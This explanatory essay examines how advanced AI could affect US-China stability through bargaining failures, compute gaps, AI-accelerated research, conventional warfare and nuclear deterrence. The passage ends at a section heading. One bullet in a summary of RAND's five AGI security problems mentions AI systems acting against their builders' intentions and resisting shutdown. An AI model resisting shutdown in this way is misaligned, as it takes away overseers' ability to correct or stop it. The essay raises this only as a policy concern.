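# Advanced AI and great-power stability: the balance of power, crises, and how states could prepare

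## What would it mean for AI to destabilise relations between great powers?

A great power is a state strong enough to affect security worldwide. For advanced AI, the two that matter most are the United States and China, though Russia is also relevant because of its nuclear arsenal. AI could destabilise relations among these states by changing which of them is stronger, weakening nuclear deterrence, speeding up a crisis until leaders lose control of it, or giving one government a reason to attack another's AI programme before that programme succeeds. Political scientists debated all of these mechanisms for other technologies long before AI became a concern, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

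### Power and stability

The balance of power is the distribution of economic and military strength among states. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) explains that new technology changes this balance both by helping a country win battles and by enriching the economy that pays for its army. The economic effect is slower, but no state keeps a military lead for long without a strong economy. Horowitz cites the Ottoman Empire and Imperial China as examples. A shift in the balance is not in itself instability, since states can rise and decline without fighting.

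Strategic stability exists when nuclear rivals have no strong reason to strike first or to build up arms. Its two parts are crisis stability, which means little temptation to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which means little temptation to add more or better weapons over time. Both rest on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. It achieves very little against a rival with a secure second strike, because enough weapons survive to destroy the attacker's cities.

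Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, described in 1960 what happens when that security is missing, an argument Acton (2013) retraces in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. If one side's weapons can destroy the other's before they are launched, each side has some reason to strike first. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, and the fear of a surprise attack becomes a motive for launching one.

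Acton treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as responses to the same fear over different lengths of time. A frightened state can raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, move existing missiles within months, and build new ones over years. China raised its alert level in October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, when Defence Minister Lin Biao feared an imminent nuclear attack. Nikita Khrushchev sent Soviet missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike.

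Governments use the phrase "strategic stability" in different ways. American officials mostly keep to the narrow sense, according to Acton, while Russian officials extend it to conventional forces. Some Chinese scholars have doubted that the concept applied to China and the United States, because the two countries were then so unequal. Negotiators could therefore agree that AI must not harm "strategic stability" while having quite different ideas of what they had agreed to.

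A long-standing objection is that wars grow out of political quarrels and have little to do with the technical features of weapons. Acton grants most of this. He claims only that if relations have already broken down, for whatever reason, no state should feel pressure to use nuclear weapons for fear that the other side is about to. Claims about AI should be similarly limited. A system that could find missile submarines would not create a quarrel over Taiwan, but it might make one much more dangerous.

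A related problem is the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI fits that description well. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that outsiders can count missiles but cannot as easily measure progress in AI, which lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

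### Why states fight when both would gain from settling

The security dilemma explains mistrust and arms races but does not, by itself, explain war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), still the standard treatment of the problem, raises this objection. Because war destroys lives and wealth, both sides would have done better to agree on the result beforehand, whatever it was. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

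In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The costs of fighting are c<sub>A</sub> for A and c<sub>B</sub> for B, so war is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

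If each side is equally likely to win and war costs each 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each. Both sides would then do better than war with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs.

The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy taking risks for their own sake, and that the two sides can divide the prize or trade it for something else. Some prizes may be impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon found indivisibility a weak explanation for war, because states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another. He thought two other obstacles were more serious.

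One reason states may fail to reach a peaceful deal is that each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff, since a state that looks stronger gets a better deal. Suppose both sides in the example put their own chance of winning at 0.65. Each then values war at 0.55, so together they demand 1.1 from a prize worth 1, and no split can satisfy both.

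States cannot easily fix this by talking. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew much more about both armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a claim that Japan's forces were good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

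The other obstacle is what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage that it has or will have. First-strike advantages create one version. If each side's chance of winning rises to 0.55 when it attacks first and falls to 0.45 when it waits, each must now get at least 0.45 from a settlement to make restraint worthwhile. The range of settlements both would accept shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the range disappears. Both sides would still prefer some bargains to war, but neither can trust the other to keep them.

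Fearon doubted that this extreme case happens often. Even in July 1914, when European leaders put great weight on attacking first, they did not conclude that war was inevitable regardless of diplomacy. A first-strike advantage more plausibly makes some other dispute harder to settle.

Fearon took more seriously the version of the argument in which power shifts over time. A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The rising state would gladly promise moderation to avoid an attack while it is weak, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it is strong. Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how steep the decline is, but history gives the worry some weight. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

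On this account, a technology's power is a poor guide to whether it will cause a war. AI would be destabilising if it made relative strength harder to judge, gave an advantage to whoever moved first, or shifted power so fast that states could not rely on each other's current promises. It could also be powerful and make relations more stable. Fearon notes that technology that makes total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely can widen the bargaining range, because states that care most about survival then have more to lose from fighting.

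### AGI and five security problems

Much of the recent debate concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why superintelligence might quickly follow AGI. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each generation can help build a better one, and progress may become very fast. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

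People mean many different things by these terms, so Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes an argument that does not depend on them. In the same volume, Fearon calls the usual description of superintelligence "more of a placeholder than a definition". He adds that sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible if a writer may credit a future machine with any power that physics allows. This seems right. Claims about what AGI would do to deterrence are worth testing only when they specify a task, such as tracking every mobile missile launcher at once.

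In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, produced the most convenient checklist of the problems under debate. Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", for example a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind. This bears directly on great-power stability, because a weapon of that sort would reward whoever used it first.
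- It might shift national power more generally, by changing contests such as hiding against finding, or precision against mass. This is the balance-of-power question, and Mitre expects the advantage to go to states that adopt the technology well, more than to the one that invents it.
- It might coach non-experts through the making of dangerous weapons. That is mainly a problem of terrorism, and it matters for great powers where an armed group could draw them into a conflict or give them a shared enemy.
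- AI systems might act on their own, against the intentions of the people who built them, and resist being switched off. The engineering of control is a subject in itself, but rivalry comes into it, since a state in a hurry may take less care.
- The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, as states arm or attack because of what they believe a rival is about to achieve. This is the centre of the whole question, and it does not require AGI to exist.

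Experts rank these very differently. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon judges wonder weapons and shifts in global power too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks, mainly because he does not expect AGI to make cities safe from nuclear weapons. He would give more attention to weapons in the hands of non-experts and, to some extent, to strategic instability. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act independently.

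Governments also cannot work through the list one item at a time. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a later talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would also alarm other states.

### From narrow AI to AGI

For years, scholars of international relations wrote almost entirely about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as recognising objects in drone footage. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Horowitz was more careful a few months later, comparing AI to electricity or the combustion engine, an "enabler" that goes into many weapons without being one. Its effect on power would then depend on how armed forces reorganised around it. For example, the British navy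 invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare.

Horowitz left open who would gain. If commercial companies led, military uses would spread quickly and gaps between countries would narrow. If the important uses came from closed defence research, or needed computing power that only the richest could afford, the leaders would pull further ahead. He deliberately set AGI aside because experts disagreed about whether it was near or centuries away, and he cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. That choice was reasonable in 2018 but would be much harder to defend today.

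RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd do not claim to know when AGI will come, but they argue for planning because a government that assumed it would not come would have no ideas ready if it did. RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants simulate a meeting of senior American officials who must recommend a response. The collection by Kreps and colleagues followed in September 2025. AI companies have also begun to study the subject. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security leaders to examine how AI may affect deterrence and national power.

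Two changes, one technical and one political, made the subject urgent in 2026. AI systems now do a large part of the engineering that produces new AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion. If so, a gap between two countries could open faster than armies or diplomats are used to. In 2024, an American congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, and by September 2026 President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

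Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears intent on racing to superintelligence, but this is only partly reassuring. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and a mistaken belief can start a war as well as a true one. Beijing and Washington will each respond to their own estimate of the American lead, whatever its actual size.

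Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely, so those estimates could diverge widely too. In that 2025 volume, Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Fearon's argument does not depend on the date, though he suspects that a shorter wait would be more dangerous because it would make panic more likely.

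### How AI might make relations steadier

Fearon's two obstacles also show where AI could help. On the problem of information, Kreps argues that crises escalate mostly because adversaries misread each other, and that AGI could model how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction before anyone ordered it. She sees the danger in the murky period before AGI arrives, so she thinks faster progress that others can observe might be safer than slow progress in secret. Her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage, and given that risk, she seems to me too optimistic.

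On the problem of commitment, Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help to monitor compliance with arms control agreements, and might even let countries bind themselves to promises that they cannot credibly make today. They also mention that if AI made everyone much richer, there would be less worth fighting over. In Fearon's model, a state with little to gain from victory behaves like a state for which war is costly. If the cost to each side in the earlier example rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the bargaining range doubles in width and runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

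Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, considers similar hopes for AI in nuclear decisions, including more reliable threat detection and better training for leaders. She argues that these depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia, her main case, uses AI in its nuclear forces. The war of 1904 illustrates the difficulty she raises. A machine that forecast events from what both governments had disclosed would have done little for the Tsar. With a machine that revealed the true strength of the Japanese army, he might have decided to settle, but he might also have learned where to attack.

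## How could AI change the balance of power?

AI could shift power too fast for states to trust each other's promises. Whether it does depends on which kinds of strength it adds to, and on whether the first country to develop advanced AI keeps its advantage or others soon catch up.

Pruet and colleagues describe three ways AI can add to a state's power: through its ability to use or threaten force, the resources it depends on, and its ability to understand what rivals are doing. Faster scientific research contributes to all three and may matter more than any single weapon.

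### Growth, science, force and knowledge

Economic growth is probably the slowest way AI could change the balance of power. At present a country can build machines quickly but cannot quickly produce skilled people to run them. If AI systems and robots could do most jobs, a country could spend part of its output on building more of them, which would increase its output and let it build still more. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts from this feedback loop. It also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. A richer state can afford larger armed forces, although a rival's nuclear weapons limit what it can do with them.

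AI also makes compute, the computing power that trains and runs it, a resource of national importance. Pruet and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a country with ten times its rival's compute would make discoveries decisively faster. They suggest that governments track how much AI output a country can sustain and how long it would need to turn its computers to national purposes in an emergency. Many scattered commercial data centres might be little help in a crisis.

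Scientific research has often changed military power by accident. The marine chronometer let merchant ships work out their longitude, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The Haber-Bosch process let Germany make explosives with less natural saltpetre, which was scarce. AI might produce many such surprises at once, mostly with civilian funding. According to Pruet and colleagues, American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Defense Department's whole budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion.

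How much AI speeds up science in general is still uncertain. Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI could even slow a field down, if researchers keep a wrong theory because it yields good predictions. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements that could settle the question.

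In conventional war, the nearer-term effects are better targeting and more effective cyberattacks. Planning may matter too, because a small advantage in how far ahead one side can plan could suddenly give it new options. Suppose one side's AI can reliably work out the consequences of a plan eight decisions ahead, and the other side's only five. The first side could then lure its opponent onto a supply route that looks attractive for six steps and becomes a trap at the seventh, which the opponent could not foresee.

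Lastly, AI could change the balance of power by helping states learn one another's secrets. Pruet and colleagues separate secrets about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from secrets about the physical world, such as how a weapon works. A system that predicts behaviour well might reconstruct the cabinet's discussion without a spy. Technical secrets are vulnerable because other capable researchers can discover them independently. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, now the basis of secure internet traffic, and kept it secret, but outside researchers found and published it years later. A state with better AI might rediscover its rival's technical secrets in a data centre, where the rival would struggle to detect the work.

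### Why the first inventor might gain most

The strongest claim about an early lead in AI is that it could be permanent. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known military version of the idea ten years later. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay on AGI, *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

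The argument depends on an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI with no agreement to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old rate. Armies have often faced opponents with slightly better equipment, but seldom with equipment several years ahead of their own. The gap would be larger if the explosion lasted longer.

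A country might also reach dominance without fighting, by outgrowing its rivals. Two economies that both grow by 3% a year keep the same relative size. But in the simple model in Forethought's essay, growth accelerates as an economy gets bigger. Output after t years is Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), where Y<sub>0</sub> is initial output and k is the strength of the loop from output to more AI labour. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so the bigger economy always grows faster.

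If k = 0.05 and two economies start at 1.5 and 1, they at first grow by 7.5% and 5% a year. After ten years they have reached 6 and 2, a ratio of 3 to 1. Three years later they have reached 60 and about 2.9, a ratio of 21 to 1. The formula soon gives infinite output, which is impossible, so at best it describes growth before some physical limit takes hold.

Forethought raises several objections to its own argument. Because countries trade, the argument has to compare trading blocs, not single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it kept that share, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible for a country that leads in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and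 the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third for a while. A government that expected its economy to double every year might still accept that loss.

Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. AI does not replace factories, raw materials or (at first) manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States, so American companies would earn most by selling their AI's services abroad. German workers, for example, would learn from an American system how to make better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from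 spreading. That effort would be difficult for a country whose companies compete to sell the technology.

### Why power might go to whoever spreads AI best

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a different lesson from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry, through their economies than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. On his account, the United States overtook Britain before the First World War because it brought machine production into most branches of its economy and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to run it. Germany's lead in much of the most advanced chemistry at the time was not decisive.

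Horowitz makes a similar point about armed forces with the example of the aircraft carrier. Several officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also considered adoption decisive. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Factory owners had the same trouble with electricity, which they first used only to replace the central engine, leaving everything else as it was.

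The historical evidence supports Ding, while the argument that the first inventor gains the most is largely a forecast. But the technologies in his history took decades to spread, and none of them could do the research for its own successor. If AI can, the inventor might be several generations ahead before any other country has put the first into wide use. Even then, better AI adds nothing to national power until factories, ministries and armies use it. A country could therefore lead in invention for years and gain less from AI than a rival with slightly worse systems and better engineers.

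### How long would a lead have to last?

Much of this disagreement is about how long a lead in AI would last. Suppose one economy is 1.5 times the size of another, and AI lets it grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%. After ten years the ratio is 1.5 × (1.30/1.05)<sup>10</sup>, or about 12.7 to 1. If the smaller economy also reaches 30% growth after two years, the ratio levels off at about 2.3 to 1. If it takes five years, the ratio levels off at about 4.4 to 1.

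The arithmetic simply assumes a date on which the follower catches up. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, asks what would make that happen or prevent it. His model follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces the data and experience that improve AI. Copying and saturated markets push the other way. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows by itself if

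βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

where ρ is the effect of quality on use, β is the effect of use on quality, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own. If each gap would close by roughly 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With feedback strengths of 0.1 each, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With strengths of 0.3 it is 0.09, and the gap widens even though the follower keeps copying. So a lead could last without any intelligence explosion.

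Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About a fifth of the runs ended in convergence, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mostly made the remaining outcomes more extreme. Where capital moved quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. A gap that large requires the leader's annual growth rate to be about 26 percentage points higher than the follower's, close to the difference in the example above.

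These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his model, so they are not probabilities. Self-improving AI appeared in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, and he set the ranges so that more than 60% of all runs would include it. Someone who doubted self-improvement would choose other ranges and get far more convergence. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and works reliably. The finding about delay is more useful. Once the leader had five times the follower's income, even a strong effort to restrict the leader's chips and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-improving AI. Followers did better against leads that came from accumulated hardware, which grow more slowly.

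### The United States and China in late 2026

The size of the American lead over China in AI varies widely with the measure used, and it is largest in chips. Analysts usually count compute in "H100-equivalents", multiples of the computing power of an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

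Large data centres show the same shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and chip data to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 the site held about 81,000 H100-equivalents and could draw 170 megawatts, roughly double its capacity in May. Epoch AI expects it to hold 141,000 by early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports an Epoch AI comparison in which Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site. China has plenty of electricity, but the newest Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity.

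China's total compute is harder to count, because much of it is foreign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, accurate only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated that China has 4.6 million now and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute also estimated that nearly a quarter of China's supply comes from renting machines abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports. New American rules have made renting much more difficult. UBS, a bank, expects Chinese firms to make nearly 90% of the country's AI processors by 2028, up from 40% in 2025, so the restrictions may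 hurt most in the next year or two.

The gap between the AI models themselves is far smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that China is about six and a half months behind, although the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays the institute's explanation that this compute advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means asking a stronger model large numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. American companies have begun to block the practice. China rejects the accusation that its developers do this maliciously.

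Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in the summer of 2026. Chinese models often lead the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. American and British evaluators found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities, but for Ding's argument, wide and cheap use matters more than having the most capable model. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country.

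In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several supposed Chinese advantages and finds that most do little for progress at the frontier of AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Talent still flows mostly towards the United States. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks that fear of losing keeps many people in Washington convinced that China is catching up, regardless of benchmark results.

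The most important recent evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

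People still direct the research at Anthropic and mostly use the models as assistants. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Staff said in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since speeding up employees does not speed up a company by the same amount. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

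If only one side had such an acceleration, a government that measured the gap in the usual way, by the lag in months, could miss most of the effect. Suppose China is 6.5 months behind, and American progress doubles in speed while Chinese progress does not. This is a strong assumption, since Chinese companies also use AI in research and learn from American models. A year later, the gap in capability would equal 18.5 months of progress at the old rate, almost three times as much as before. But American companies would have passed China's new level only about nine months earlier, so the lag would have grown only from 6.5 months to about nine.

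Outsiders may not see the shift at all. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on METR's findings, points out that the acceleration is clear only if models that Anthropic has not released are included. Based on the public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

### What wears a lead away

A country that leads in AI can lose its advantage to spies. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. This seems right while thousands of people know how the best systems work. A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects the problem to shrink once AI systems do the research. Few people would then know anything worth stealing, and human spies could not join a research team made up of AI systems. The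 leading country's AI might also defend its networks better. If so, theft would be easiest early on, and a lead that survived that period could become harder to close.

Rivals can copy advances in AI without stealing anything. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with thinking time. Forethought thinks that the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. If a company sells access to its model, rivals can train on the answers, and if it sells robots, they can buy one and take it apart. Firms have begun to withhold more information. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's public report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what is speeding up the company's AI development would risk giving others a roadmap, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating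 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

Factories take years to build, which slows the leader and the follower alike. Sytsma gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Even after that wait, a follower that has copied the leader's designs may be unable to make them well. CXMT, a Chinese memory manufacturer, has started to produce the type of memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable, the Hindustan Times article reports. China is also held back by software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented. The supply of chips is the most durable part of the American lead, because an advantage in chip production can last most of a decade, while an advantage in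 ideas may last months.

Armed forces also add delays. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. Someone would still have to set up production, and a military would then have to make thousands of small decisions about training, command and supply, among people who disagree and don't share all their information. He doubts that any intelligence can remove this difficulty, because it comes from human interests. The state that first used AI to reform its defence industry might therefore make the largest military gain, and he thinks that such reform would depend more on the quality of the state's government than on its AI.

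### Attack and defence in conventional war

A lead in AI is more threatening if the technology makes territory easier to take than to hold. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides put more resources into the same kind of fight, the growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When armies are small, defenders cannot cover a long border, and a somewhat larger attacking force can get through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front, further growth on both sides favours the defender.

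Cyberattacks can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has not, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). If p is 0.1, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. If better AI raises p to 0.5 for both sides, it has 25. At 0.9 it has 9 again, because the defender has repaired about 90 of the flaws. Someone who saw only the rise from 9 to 25 would conclude that AI favours attack, but that might no longer be true a few years later.

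Fearon expects AGI to favour defence in land warfare if more than one state has it. Better sensors and targeting increase both sides' firepower, but the attacker has to expose itself by crossing open ground. Drones have already hindered Russian advances in Ukraine in this way. He adds that mutual hacking might mildly discourage attack, since a commander who suspects that an enemy is inside his systems cannot rely on any complicated operation. However, drones have also helped attackers, as in Azerbaijan's conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh.

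Both arguments are about rivals with similar technology. Fearon is less confident about a period in which only one rival can find every weakness in its own networks while disabling the other's communications and sensors. He thinks this could greatly strengthen that side's conventional operations for a time. Taiwan is the most important example for the great powers. At the start of an invasion, China could use AI-enhanced targeting to destroy American bases and missiles in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. Fearon thinks that mobile launchers, submarines and backup communications could restore the defence if the United States and its partners have time to build them.

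## Could AI destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate?

A country that used AI to win the conventional battle for Taiwan would still face an enemy with nuclear weapons. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that this limits what any lead in AI can achieve. No country, however rich or well armed, can safely invade a state that has a secure second strike.

His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States' and 2% the size of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable power to make the Kim government stop building its own.

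Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. Two states that both care intensely about Taiwan could still keep raising the risk until it led to catastrophe. But a country whose economy had grown to ten times the size of its rival's could not simply turn its wealth into conquest.

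If AI removed the threat of retaliation, a lead in AI could bring the kind of dominance that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner describe. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) therefore treats the survival of deterrence as a central question in the race between the United States and China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the question in *Foreign Affairs* and then in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They describe three ways to defeat retaliation: destroy all of the rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, but they are less sure about the case where AI progress becomes extremely fast.

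### How nearly perfect would an attack have to be?

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons in 100 separate places, and an attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%, and on average five survive. If the attacker's chance against each weapon rises to 0.999, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 9.5%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 0.9999 against each weapon.

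These figures change a lot if the failures are linked. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. If the 100 weapons are on five submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, the chance that at least one weapon survives is only about 23%. Linked failures matter most for a country such as Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

The attacker's mistakes can be linked too. Suppose its plan has a 90% chance of working perfectly and a 10% chance of failing because it misunderstood how the enemy hides its forces, in which case each weapon has a 50% chance of surviving. On average, the attacker still destroys 95 of the 100 weapons. But the chance that any survive is 10%, compared with 99.4% if failures were independent. If the plan fails, about 50 weapons survive. Linked failures therefore make retaliation much less likely, but much larger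 if it happens.

A reckless leader might accept the risk of a disarming strike if anyone could estimate it. But tests of individual sensors and missiles might show that each works 99.9% of the time, yet miss an error that affects all of them. If there is a 5% chance of such an error, the risk of retaliation is at least 5%, however reliable the parts are. Much of Fearon's case against a disarming strike rests on the difficulty of estimating this risk. Thousands of uncertain steps must all go right together, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target, so he cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

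### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

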